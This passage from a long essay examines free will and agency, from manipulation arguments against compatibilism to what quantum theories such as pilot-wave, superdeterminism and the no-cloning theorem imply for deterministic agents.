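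To test whether Diana's plan matters, suppose that lightning, instead of Diana, assembled exactly the same zygote. Ernie would have the same childhood, the same thoughts and the same reasons for his act. It is hard to believe that he would be responsible in this version but not in the original, since Diana's plan changes nothing in his life. Her plan may mean that she is to blame too, but two people can both be to blame for the same thing. The soft line is therefore a good reply to some versions of Plum's story but a weak reply to Ernie's.

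### Accepting that the manipulated man may be free

McKenna replies to Pereboom by taking the four cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum can feel remorse or pride, resent an insult and care what others think of him. Someone without a settled view about free will should treat Plum's responsibility as an open question. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, it should also be an open question when neuroscientists control him. McKenna doesn't have to prove that Plum is responsible in that case, because the incompatibilist's argument requires that he clearly isn't.

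Pereboom replies that open-minded people should let clear cases guide their judgement of unclear ones, and that Plum's lack of responsibility in Case 1 is clear. McKenna concedes that the manipulation cases are some evidence for incompatibilism, but he thinks other cases are evidence against it. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. The experience taught her to value life as something not to be wasted. She didn't choose it, yet most people would regard her as free when she acts on that value. Pereboom admits that this counts against his view.

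McKenna adds that we should trust our judgements about people like Ann more than our judgements about professors controlled by radio, because we learned to apply the idea of responsibility to ordinary people. Pereboom replies, following Spinoza, that people think they are free because they don't know what causes their desires, so our familiar judgements about ordinary cases may be unreliable. But this doesn't explain our judgement about Ann, since we know what caused her values and still regard her as free.

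The hard line is easier to accept for Ernie than for Plum. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie intending him to perform a certain act thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether he is responsible for the act, and Fischer thinks the same is true of Diana's intention. McKenna, who is cautious about Plum, thinks compatibilists can say outright that Ernie acts freely.

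Still, many people hesitate to blame Ernie fully once they know about Diana. Patrick Todd argues that even this hesitation is a problem for compatibilists. If her plan makes Ernie *less* blameworthy, and he doesn't differ from anyone else in a deterministic world, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. McKenna is willing to accept that manipulation reduces blame, but denies that this is decisive. A compatibilist could instead say that people are mistaken to hesitate, and do so because they are thinking about Diana rather than Ernie. This seems the better answer, because imagining lightning in her place removes much of the reason to hesitate without changing anything about him.

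The zygote argument might also support scepticism without supporting incompatibilism. Demetriou (later Mickelson) argues that it is invalid because determinism may not be what makes Ernie unfree. He also didn't create himself, which nobody could do in an indeterministic world either. A small change to the story supports her point. If Diana could make Ernie's act only 99% likely, and he performed it, anyone who thought he wasn't responsible in the original story would hardly change their mind. If self-creation is what he lacks, the zygote argument leads back to Strawson's regress and depends on the same disputed demand for self-creation.

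### What the sceptics leave in place

Pereboom denies the kind of responsibility that involves *basic desert*. A person who deserves blame in this sense deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, not because blaming her would have good effects or because people have agreed to rules that allow it. Even if she doesn't deserve blame in this sense, her acts might show that she is dangerous or needs to change. Pereboom would keep most of our responses to wrongdoing, apart from resentment and indignation, and says we can celebrate a life like Ann's without supposing that she deserves credit for it.

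He also accepts that people deliberate and act for reasons, and argues that they can settle what they do even in a deterministic world. On his view, Plum in Case 4 is an agent who weighs his options, decides to kill White and carries out his decision, but he doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense.

Strawson's argument depends on agency, because its regress starts from the premise that people do things for reasons that reflect how they are. He concludes that it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the natural colour of their hair. This claim about justice allows that people have more influence over their actions than over their hair colour. He also says that many forms of punishment and reward appear to be practically indispensable.

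Popular books often seem to go further. In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris writes that thoughts and intentions arise from background causes that we are unaware of and can't consciously control. In *Determined* (2023), the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky challenges his opponents to find a neuron, or a brain, whose activity is independent of its biological past. He even says that circumstances change our minds and that we don't change them ourselves. A reader could easily conclude that people only watch what their brains do.

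In a 2014 reply to Harris, Daniel Dennett argued that Harris had refuted a confused idea of free will and given too little attention to the compatibilist one. Dennett also objected to treating the self as a conscious witness, separate from the processes that produce its thoughts. If those processes are part of the person, a decision that comes from them is the person's own. Fischer similarly objected in a review of *Determined* that Sapolsky's challenge assumes that free will requires exemption from prior causes, which compatibilists deny.

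These replies don't refute Strawson or Pereboom, who argue against desert without assuming that the self is a spectator. The replies do show that the evidence in the popular books can't establish that there are no agents. Sapolsky describes how genes, hormones and upbringing shape what people want, but this is compatible with their wants causing what they do. Harris says that choices matter and warns against fatalism, since someone who stays in bed to see what happens has also made a choice. His claim that we can't decide what we will decide is like Strawson's point about ultimate control. An agent can lack that control and still act, as a spider does when it chases a fly without having decided to be hungry.

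## Whether quantum probability is ignorance of a deterministic state

Whether anyone's acts are determined depends partly on quantum mechanics, where physicists use probabilities at the most basic level. They describe an electron by a quantum state, or wave function, $\psi$, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each place the electron might turn up. By the Born rule, the probability of finding it at a place is the squared magnitude of the amplitude there, $|\psi|^2$. The rule does not explain why one electron turns up on the left and another with the same quantum state turns up on the right.

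The two electrons may have differed in some way that the quantum state leaves out. These missing facts, called hidden variables, may have determined where each electron was found. Quantum probability would then be epistemic, like the probability that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace. It would come from coarse-graining, because many complete states would share one quantum state, just as several micro-states of the woman choosing between tea and coffee share the macro-state "deliberating". Alternatively, the quantum state may leave nothing out, and the probability may be an objective chance.

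### Particles guided by a wave

Louis de Broglie presented pilot-wave theory in 1927, and David Bohm revived it in 1952. In this theory, every particle always has an exact position, and the wave function is a physical field that steers it. The Schrödinger equation determines how the wave changes. The guidance equation gives the particle's velocity. For one particle, in units that make its mass and Planck's constant drop out, it is

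$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \operatorname{Im}\frac{\nabla\psi}{\psi} = \nabla S,$$

where $S$ is the phase of the wave, so that $\psi = |\psi|e^{iS}$. The particle moves in the direction in which the phase increases fastest, and it moves faster where the phase changes more steeply. Neither equation contains a probability. Together, the wave and the particle's position at one time fix both at all later times.

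Probability comes in because nobody knows the starting positions. Suppose that many particles share the same wave, and let $\rho$ be the density of their positions. If $\rho = |\psi|^2$ at the start, the two remain equal, because they obey the same equation:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho\,\mathbf{v}) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial |\psi|^2}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(|\psi|^2\,\mathbf{v}) = 0.$$

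Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity from the guidance equation. Each density changes in a region only by flowing in or out, and both flow at the same velocity. So if the Born rule holds at one moment, it holds at every later moment, and the theory then makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

In textbook quantum mechanics, a measurement collapses the wave function, so a wave spread over several outcomes suddenly becomes a wave for only one. In pilot-wave theory, when an electron meets a detector, the wave instead splits into packets that no longer overlap, one for each outcome, and the particles end up inside one packet. The empty packets still exist, but they no longer affect how the particles move, so physicists can ignore them. The levels fail to mesh in Butterfield's example because, with the same wave, the particles can end up in either packet, depending on their exact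 positions. If the positions follow $|\psi|^2$, the probability that the particles end up in a given packet is exactly the Born probability.

Potter and colleagues also argue against determinism by citing zero-point energy, the energy that remains in a system at absolute zero, as evidence that particles lack exact states. But pilot-wave theory, which gives particles exact positions, predicts the same energy. In the lowest energy state of a particle in a box, the phase of the wave is the same everywhere at any given moment, so $\nabla S = 0$ and the particle sits still. The energy comes from the shape of the wave, so the particle doesn't need to jitter.

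### Where the Born rule might come from

In 1953, Wolfgang Pauli and Joseph Keller objected that a deterministic theory should not simply assume a special distribution of starting positions. If the Born rule is an extra assumption, the theory hardly explains quantum probability. Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier responded by adding random fluctuations to the theory, so it was no longer deterministic. Later defenders argued that $|\psi|^2$ is the natural measure of which starting conditions are typical for a universe. Antony Valentini argued in 1991 that particles could start with a different distribution and approach the Born rule over time, much as a hot drink cools to room temperature.

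Valentini measures the departure from the Born rule by

$$H = \int \rho \,\ln\frac{\rho}{|\psi|^2}\, dq,$$

where $q$ stands for the positions of all the particles. $H$ is zero if $\rho$ equals $|\psi|^2$ everywhere, and positive otherwise. The exact value of $H$ never changes, because the ratio $\rho/|\psi|^2$ stays constant along each particle's path. To find a quantity that can fall, Valentini divides space into small cells and replaces both densities by their averages within each cell, marked with a bar:

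$$\bar{H} = \int \bar{\rho} \,\ln\frac{\bar{\rho}}{\overline{|\psi|^2}}\, dq.$$

Stirring milk into coffee has a similar effect. Every tiny drop remains either milk or coffee, but soon each spoonful contains the same mixture. Valentini proved that $\bar{H}$ never exceeds its starting value if the two densities start without fine structure inside the cells. The theorem does not show that $\bar{H}$ reaches zero.

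In *Dynamical Origin of Quantum Probabilities* (2005), Valentini and Westman simulated a particle in a square box with sides about 3.14 units long. The wave combined 16 energy states with equal weights and random phases. The particle's starting positions followed the distribution for the lowest energy state alone, a single hump in the middle of the box. The paths were irregular, and two that began 0.005 units apart ended 1.4 units apart. After one full cycle of the wave, about 12.6 units of time, the smoothed distribution of positions closely matched $|\psi|^2$. $\bar{H}$ fell roughly exponentially with a time constant of about 4, compared with a rough theoretical estimate of 1.3. Mixing was fastest near the points where the wave almost vanished, which moved around the box.

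The pilot-wave equations work equally well backwards in time, so for every state that approaches the Born rule there is another that moves away from it. Valentini and Westman exclude the second kind by assuming that the starting state has no fine structure, as physicists do when they explain why heat flows from hot to cold. A wave with few energy states may also mix the particles poorly. Abraham, Colin and Valentini (2013), in *Long-time relaxation in pilot-wave theory*, again found that $\bar{H}$ fell roughly exponentially with 25 energy states. With only four, followed for 50 cycles, it sometimes levelled off at more than 10% of its starting value. According to *The trouble with pilot-wave theory* (2024), the results hold only for de Broglie's original dynamics.

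If the explanation succeeds, the Born rule is no longer a law. *Pilot-wave theory and the search for new physics* (2024) describes it as a state of statistical equilibrium, like a gas that has settled to one temperature. Particles in the early universe might then have violated the rule, and *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics* (2024) treats this as an empirical question. Every system tested so far has followed the rule. A violation would be strong evidence that the probabilities come from ignorance, since ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't allow one.

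### 't Hooft's cellular automaton

The physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed a different deterministic state in his book *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and a fixed rule updates the cells step by step. 't Hooft suggests that the world works roughly like this at a scale far smaller than any known particle. In his proposal, the world is in exactly one state of the automaton at each moment, and the rule determines the next state.

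A very small system shows how this could fit the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Suppose that it has three states and the rule takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. In matrix form, the rule is

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$U$ is unitary, as a law of motion in quantum mechanics must be. A physicist who doesn't know which state the system is in can therefore write a quantum state $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3)$, with $|\alpha_i|^2$ as the probability of state $i$. After one step it becomes $(\alpha_3, \alpha_1, \alpha_2)$, so her probabilities move round the cycle along with the system. Her quantum state is a superposition, a combination of several states, but the system is always in exactly one of them. 't Hooft thinks all superpositions in quantum mechanics are convenient descriptions of this kind.

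This example is far too simple to show that he is right. Physicists would have to find an automaton whose large-scale behaviour matches that of real particles, including the interference patterns that electrons produce, and nobody has found one.

### Whether the quantum state is also only knowledge

Pilot-wave theory and 't Hooft's view both make quantum probabilities epistemic, but only 't Hooft's view makes the quantum state epistemic too. In pilot-wave theory, the wave is as real as the particles, and two electrons at the same position will move differently if their waves differ. On 't Hooft's view, the wave function expresses what a physicist knows about the automaton. Supporters of QBism, another interpretation, treat the quantum state as a person's expectations, but they don't believe in an underlying state that fixes the outcomes.

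A 2012 theorem by Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph makes it harder to hold that the quantum state is only knowledge. "It is red" and "it is an ace" express different knowledge, but both are true of the ace of hearts. If quantum states were like this, two different ones would sometimes describe the same physical state. The theorem considers two systems, each prepared in one of two quantum states, and a joint measurement with four possible results. Quantum mechanics rules out a different result for each of the four joint preparations. If both systems were sometimes in a physical state compatible with either quantum state, the result in those cases could not depend on which preparation had been made, so the measurement would sometimes give a result that quantum mechanics rules out.

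DeBrota and List (2025) point out in *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* that the theorem assumes that the two preparations are independent. 't Hooft has reason to reject this assumption, since he rejects a similar one in response to Bell's theorem.

### What Bell's theorem demands

In 1964, John Bell proved that hidden variables can't reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics under certain conditions. Experimenters usually test a version from 1969, known as CHSH after its four authors. A source sends two particles to distant laboratories. Each laboratory has a device with two settings, 0 and 1, and each measurement gives $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose that a hidden state $\lambda$ fixes the result for every setting. Call the results $x_0$ and $x_1$ in one laboratory and $y_0$ and $y_1$ in the other. For each pair of particles,

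$$x_0y_0 + x_0y_1 + x_1y_0 - x_1y_1 = x_0(y_0+y_1) + x_1(y_0-y_1).$$

Since $y_0$ and $y_1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, one bracket is zero and the other is $2$ or $-2$, so the total is $2$ or $-2$. Write $E_{ab}$ for the average product of the two results when the settings are $a$ and $b$. Averaging over many pairs then gives

$$S = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11} \le 2.$$

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger $S$ for entangled particles, whose joint quantum state doesn't divide into one state for each particle. With suitable settings, the first three averages are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the last is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so $S = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

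The derivation makes two assumptions about $\lambda$. By *locality*, the result in one laboratory does not depend on the setting in the other. The other assumption is needed because nobody can measure the same pair at both settings, so each of the four averages comes from different pairs. To combine them, one has to assume *measurement independence*, that hidden states occur equally often whatever the settings are:

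$$\rho(\lambda \mid a, b) = \rho(\lambda).$$

Bell also showed that $S$ cannot exceed 2 even if $\lambda$ fixes only the probabilities of the results, as long as what happens in one laboratory does not influence the other. Giving up determinism alone therefore cannot explain a higher value.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, tested the bound with electrons in two diamonds 1.28 kilometres apart in Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance, and each laboratory chose its setting and finished its measurement within that time. A third laboratory signalled when the electrons were entangled, so the experimenters couldn't bias the sample by leaving out failed measurements. The experiment gave $S = 2.42 \pm 0.20$ in 245 trials over 220 hours. On the most cautious analysis, if Bell's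 assumptions held, the probability of a violation at least this large would be at most 0.039. That is modest evidence on its own, but *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports that two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later.

A theory in which hidden variables fix a single result for each measurement must therefore give up locality or measurement independence. Pilot-wave theory gives up locality. Two entangled particles share one wave, and the velocity of each depends on the exact position of the other, however far away. If the positions follow the Born rule, nobody can use this influence to send a message, because the overall statistics in one laboratory don't depend on the measurement setting in the other. The influence is still hard to reconcile with relativity, which has no universal "now" at which a distant particle could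 respond. 't Hooft instead gives up measurement independence to keep locality.

DeBrota and List divide Bell's assumptions more finely. They state seven claims that can't all be true if quantum mechanics is right, although any six can be. For example, one could reject one claim and keep the other six by holding that a measurement result is a fact only relative to an observer. None of the seven is determinism, which supports the point that rejecting determinism doesn't by itself resolve the conflict.

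### Why physicists call independence "free choice"

Bell called the measurement settings "free variables". Theories that deny that the settings are independent of the hidden states are *superdeterministic*, and in 1990 he wrote that in such a theory "the apparent free will of experimenters, and any other apparent randomness, would be illusory". Physicists still often call measurement independence the free-choice assumption, but the derivation of Bell's inequality requires only that the hidden states occur with the same frequencies at different settings, which doesn't involve anyone's will.

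Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, interpret the independence assumption as the claim that random sampling yields representative samples. If half the apples in a crate are red and someone sorts them blindly into two boxes, about half the apples in each box should be red. The same would be true if a computer sorted them by a deterministic rule unrelated to colour. A person with free will, however, could make the samples unrepresentative by choosing red apples for one box. Independence therefore neither requires free will nor follows from it.

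Superdeterminism is therefore much stronger than determinism. In *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, Waegell (2026) imagines someone who divides a pack of cards face down into two piles and finds that one is all red and the other all black. Anyone who saw this would reject the method. In a superdeterministic world, the same kind of pattern would occur in hidden facts that nobody could see, even though the method had passed every check.

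Waegell and McQueen describe three ways this could happen. The universe might have started in a very special state, statistical flukes might keep occurring, or a law might forbid certain combinations of settings and hidden states. Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky (2023) developed a model of the first kind, in which every point of space contains its own inner universe that obeys pilot-wave theory, and all the inner universes start out identical. The starting condition is simple, but an infinity of inner universes is a lot to assume in order to keep locality.

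The settings could also be related to the hidden state because they influence it backwards in time. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes such retrocausal theories from superdeterminism, where the hidden state determines or constrains the settings. A retrocausal theory need not limit the experimenter's freedom to choose the settings.

Waegell and McQueen argue that superdeterminism threatens free will more than ordinary determinism does, though many philosophers think it doesn't. Suppose an experimenter measures a batch of photons with her filters at certain angles. In a superdeterministic world, if she had chosen different angles, she would have received a different batch. So she couldn't have measured the same batch at other angles, even if she had wanted to. She therefore lacked the ability to do so by the tests that Ayer, Hobart and the new dispositionalists use. Waegell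 and McQueen allow that she could still have acted freely on Frankfurt's account, which requires only that her desires fit together in the right way.

The restriction is real, though it has little to do with agency. The experimenter can turn the filters to any angle she likes, for her own reasons, but she can't turn them while a hidden fact about the photons stays the same.

Superdeterminism does more damage to science. In 1976, Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser complained that people could use it to reject any experimental result. For example, a drug might seem to work only because a hidden factor had put the patients who would have recovered anyway into the treatment group. Waegell and McQueen agree that such a world would systematically mislead experimenters, though they call superdeterminism pre-scientific rather than unscientific.

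### Stars, quasars and a hundred thousand volunteers

Experimenters can't prove that measurement settings are independent of hidden states, but they can make a connection less plausible. Handsteiner (2016), in *Cosmic Bell Test*, describes an experiment that used light from Milky Way stars to choose the settings. *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018) describes one that used light from much more distant quasars. Both experiments violated Bell's bound. Any local process that linked the settings to the photons must have begun at least about 600 years ago in the first experiment and about 7.8 billion years ago in the second. Most such processes are hard to believe, but the experiments don't exclude a connection that goes back to the Big Bang.

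Bell had suggested letting people choose the settings. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes the BIG Bell Test, in which about 100,000 volunteers played an online game that rewarded unpredictable typing. The 97,347,490 zeros and ones they typed determined the settings for 13 experiments in 12 laboratories, most of them on 30 November 2016. The players' choices weren't very random. They typed zero 52% of the time and switched from one digit to the other 64% of the time. This didn't invalidate the test, because a pattern in the choices matters only if it is related to the hidden states.

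The results contradicted Bell's assumptions, though *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) notes that most of the experiments needed additional assumptions. For example, light can cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, much faster than people can type, so the timing of the choices could not rule out signals between the laboratories.

Abellán and colleagues say that human free choice closes the gap that random number generators leave. A superdeterminist would reply that brains are made of particles too, so their states might also be related to the hidden states. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018), which covers one of the 13 experiments, measures how strongly a local theory would have to constrain the players' choices, and acknowledges that no experiment can close the gap completely. Other experiments used light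 from quasars instead of players to choose the measurement settings, so choosing them can't require free will.

### The Free Will Theorem

John Conway and Simon Kochen published the Free Will Theorem in 2006 and a stronger version in 2009. The theorem states that if experimenters' choices are not a function of the past, then neither are the responses of certain particles.

Their proof uses particles for which measuring squared spin along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0. There are 33 directions for which no list of 1s and 0s satisfies this rule throughout, so a particle can't have a fixed result for every direction. Its result for one direction might still depend on which other directions the experimenter measures with it. To exclude this, Conway and Kochen consider two entangled particles, which always give the same result for the same direction. If no influence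 travels faster than light, the result from one particle can't depend on what the experimenter measures on the other. So if the past fixed the results, they would form a list that satisfies the rule for all 33 directions, which is impossible.

Hossenfelder (2012) points out in *The Free Will Function* that Conway and Kochen's free will theorem can't show that people have free will, because it assumes that experimenters choose freely. She thinks arguing for free will from quantum indeterminism is also circular if the case for indeterminism relies on Bell's theorem, which makes a similar assumption. Conway and Kochen call a particle "free" if the past doesn't fix its response. This is just indeterminism, and it doesn't mean that the particle has goals or controls anything.

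Sheldon Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2010 that Conway and Kochen's free will theorem shows nothing new about deterministic theories. It doesn't rule out pilot-wave theory, for instance, because that theory is nonlocal. They also rejected Conway and Kochen's claim that the theorem rules out theories in which particles respond by chance. In 2014, Eric Cator and Klaas Landsman restated the theorem so that the past may determine the measurement settings too, as long as the settings are statistically independent of the particles. If that independence is enough, the theorem doesn't require experimenters to have free will.

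### Accounts without hidden variables

Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. In it, the wave always obeys the Schrödinger equation, as in pilot-wave theory, but there are no particle positions to single out one packet. Every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the wave, together with an observer who sees it. The theory is therefore deterministic without hidden variables. It avoids the conclusion of Bell's theorem because measurements don't have single results.

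It is hard to say what probability means in the many-worlds interpretation, where every outcome happens. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person would weight branches by the Born rule when deciding what to do. Others say that an observer who hasn't yet looked at a result doesn't know which branch she is in. Her probabilities would then express ignorance of her own place in the world, since she could know the complete state of the universe and still be unsure what she was about to see.

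On objective-collapse theories, the wave really collapses, by chance and without anyone measuring it. In the version that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle collapses about once every $10^{16}$ seconds, or a few hundred million years. A visible object may contain $10^{23}$ particles, so one of them collapses about every $10^{-7}$ seconds. Because the particles' states are entangled, that one collapse gives the whole object a definite position. These theories make slightly different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics. Experiments have ruled out some versions but have not yet detected a spontaneous collapse.

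| Account | Deterministic? | What the probabilities express | What it gives up after Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot-wave theory | yes | ignorance of particle positions | locality |
| Cellular automaton ('t Hooft) | yes | ignorance of the automaton's state | measurement independence |
| Many-worlds | yes | disputed | single results |
| Objective collapse | no | objective chance | locality |

### Whether determinism only relocates randomness

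Klaas Landsman objects that deterministic theories can't account for the randomness of quantum results. Suppose a physicist makes a very long series of measurements, each with two equally likely results. Quantum mechanics predicts that the series will almost certainly be random in the sense that no computer program much shorter than the series could produce it. In pilot-wave theory, each result follows from a starting position, so a simple rule for the starting positions would yield a short program for the results. The starting positions must therefore be as random as the results, and the theory has only moved the randomness to an earlier time.

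Landsman concludes that such theories are not deterministic, but he admits that his notion of determinism is stronger than most people's. A world can be deterministic in the ordinary sense even if nothing explains its first state. His argument works better as a criticism of how much these theories explain. Valentini's mixing process may explain why many different starting distributions would lead to the Born rule, but this still requires assuming that the starting positions have no fine structure.

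Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin argued in 2019 that even classical physics need not be deterministic. Physicists usually describe a position by a real number, which has infinitely many digits. Take a number between 0 and 1 in binary, and suppose that at each step a system doubles it and drops the whole-number part:

$$x \to 2x \bmod 1.$$

Each step moves every digit one place to the left. The first digit shows whether $x$ is in the left or right half of the interval, so after 60 steps the half that $x$ is in depends on the digit that started in the 61st place. If the interval is one metre long, that digit represents a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

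Del Santo and Gisin deny that all such digits already exist. They propose that each digit has a propensity, or tendency, to become 1. The first digits have definite values, but digits far enough along have a propensity of exactly one half and become definite only later. Their proposal keeps the equations and successful predictions of classical physics, but the present no longer fixes the future.

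The argument from finite information, which Potter and colleagues also use, is doubtful. Gisin's comparison of the unmeasurable digits of real numbers to hidden variables is better. Nobody has ever measured a position to 61 binary digits, so the success of classical mechanics was never evidence that all those digits exist. But the same measurements are also consistent with the digits existing, so the comparison doesn't show that classical physics is indeterministic.

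### What each answer would mean for agency

Present evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right, or even whether our world is deterministic. In any case, the three claims about agency concern all possible worlds, while physicists study only ours. To apply physics to the claims, we also need the premise that our world contains agents. Few people would deny this, since even a cat stalking a mouse seems to be an agent.

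| If our world contains agents and is | A: agency is compatible with determinism | B: agency requires determinism | C: agency requires indeterminism |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic (pilot-wave, 't Hooft, many-worlds) | true | undecided | false |
| indeterministic (objective collapse, Del Santo and Gisin) | undecided | false | undecided |

If pilot-wave theory were correct, Steward accepts that she would have to give up her view of agency. Claim B would remain possible but unproved, because one deterministic world with agents doesn't show that there couldn't be agents in an indeterministic one. If an objective-collapse theory were correct, claim B would be false. A follower of Hobart could still hold that motives must determine acts, provided the collapses never broke the connection between motives and acts. Claims A and C would remain undecided, because the existence of agents in an indeterministic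 world doesn't show whether they could exist in a deterministic one.

The difference between ignorance and objective chance also affects van Inwagen's replays of Alice's choice between lying and telling the truth. In a pilot-wave world, if God restored everything, she would make the same choice every time. If God restored only the wave and let the particle positions vary according to the Born rule, she might tell the truth in some replays and lie in others. In an objective-collapse world, her choice might vary even if God restored everything. In a many-worlds universe, if her choice depended on a quantum event, every replay would contain an Alice who told the truth and another who lied.

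Alice could not tell whether she lived in the pilot-wave world or the objective-collapse world. The two theories give her choices almost exactly the same probabilities, and her character and reasons would be the same in both. Anyone who thinks she controls her choice only in the pilot-wave world therefore has to explain how the exact positions of particles, which she can neither know nor influence, give her control.

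## What an agent needs from physics

We can ask what physics must provide before anything can act, whatever its deepest laws turn out to be. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) approach this question in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* by describing a kind of physical system that they think could never be an agent and working out what it lacks.

They set three conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. The exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet costs her 10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

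$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3,$$

and she should take the bus if the bus is worth more than that. Adlam and colleagues don't suppose that people really do such sums, or that agents always manage to do what is best. Still, their conditions demand more than agency in the minimal sense, since a spider may run towards a shaking thread without comparing anything.

The conditions matter for physics because using information more than once involves copying it. Someone who knows the population of California can use the figure to estimate the state's energy consumption, then use it again to estimate its banana consumption. The figure stays in her memory throughout, so each calculation must use a copy. Likewise, the woman going to campus has to use one copy of her model to imagine walking and another to imagine taking the bus.

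### Why nothing can copy an unknown quantum state

The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Adlam and colleagues prove it from the linearity of quantum mechanics, but a proof from inner products is shorter. The inner product $\langle\psi|\varphi\rangle$ of two states measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if the states are the same, and 0 if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. As an isolated system evolves, the inner product of any two of its possible states never changes.

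Suppose that a machine could copy both $\psi$ and $\varphi$ onto a blank system in state $R$:

$$|\psi\rangle|R\rangle \to |\psi\rangle|\psi\rangle, \qquad |\varphi\rangle|R\rangle \to |\varphi\rangle|\varphi\rangle.$$

To get the inner product for a pair of systems, we multiply the inner products for each. Before the copying, this gives $\langle\psi|\varphi\rangle \times 1$, because the blank is the same in both cases. Afterwards it gives $\langle\psi|\varphi\rangle^2$. The two must be equal, so

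$$\langle\psi|\varphi\rangle = \langle\psi|\varphi\rangle^2,$$

and the only solutions are 0 and 1. It doesn't help if the machine itself ends up in a different state in each case. That would multiply the right-hand side by a further number no larger than 1 in size, and states that partly overlap would still not satisfy the equation.

A machine can therefore copy two different states only if they are perfectly distinguishable. Ordinary copying relies on this exception. If a system is sure to be in one of a known set of perfectly distinguishable states, called a basis, a machine built for that basis can copy the system's state any number of times.

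### A purely quantum agent

Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum if it undergoes neither collapse nor decoherence. Decoherence happens when a system's surroundings pick up information about it, which in practice destroys interference between its different possible states. Air and light constantly do this to a rock, so we always find the rock in a fairly definite place. In a purely quantum environment, things don't reliably occupy the states of any particular basis, so an agent could not know in advance which states to build its copying machinery for.

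This makes it hard to build a model. The agent could move an unknown state from the environment into its memory, but its model would then describe something no longer in the environment. Comparing actions is also hard, because the agent needs a fresh copy of the model for each one. It could not try two actions in superposition on a single copy, because the result would not show which outcome came from which action.

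Adlam and colleagues then make the task easier by supposing that the environment contains an unlimited supply of systems in the same unknown state. The agent can now build a model and try out its options, but it still can't reliably perform the best one. For example, an agent might want a system to be in state 0, and be able either to leave the system alone or to flip it, which swaps 0 and 1. It tries each action on a spare copy, then acts on a third copy according to the results. If the copies are all in state 1, only flipping succeeds in the tests, so the agent flips the third copy and gets state 0. If instead a measurement would find each copy in state 0 with probability 3/4, leaving the system alone is the better action, but the agent can't reliably choose it. Because quantum evolution is linear, an agent that responds correctly to each definite test result must respond to a superposition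 of results with a superposition of actions, and its deliberations generally become entangled with the system it acts on. In one circuit that Adlam and colleagues describe, the probability of ending in state 0 is 0.625, compared with 0.75 if the agent had left the system alone without deliberating.

Imperfect copying doesn't rescue the agent either. If a machine makes $M$ equally good copies of one unknown two-level system, the best possible fidelity, which is the probability that a copy passes a test for being the original, is

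$$\frac{2M+1}{3M}.$$

Each copy's average fidelity to the original is 5/6 for two copies and 7/9 for three, and it falls towards 2/3 as the agent makes more copies to compare more actions. A state picked at random would average 1/2. Adlam and colleagues ran four circuits on 26 test states, and the average probability of reaching the desired state was about two-thirds. When they supplied perfect copies, a circuit that tried only one action did as well as one that compared two. They think better circuits might be possible, but their argument from linearity rules out one that always picks the best action.

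### Records that can be copied

All three conditions can be met if the systems around the agent are in states from a known basis. Decoherence puts ordinary large objects in such states, even in the many-worlds interpretation, where the wave function never collapses. So agents of this kind need stable records that they can read repeatedly and copy without disturbing them.

Records of this kind are a much weaker requirement than determinism. They can exist in a world whose microphysics is indeterministic, as in objective-collapse theories, and they need not be perfect, because many noisy parts can together keep a reliable record. Determinism also doesn't guarantee them. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, but a system that always obeyed it without decoherence could not meet the conditions. Adlam and colleagues say their framework is neutral about whether deliberation is deterministic,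 as long as it isn't entirely random.

An agent might do without a model if it had a table listing the best action for every situation. Adlam and colleagues reply that the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, but this shows only that the table is impractical. They also accept that a purely quantum system could carry out a single calculation exactly, since this needs no copying. A simple reflex might therefore not need copyable records. But the problem with moving states into memory instead of copying them is more general. A spider's record of where the fly is would be useless if making the record removed the fly. Any agent that represents things still present in its surroundings has to get information about them without removing them.

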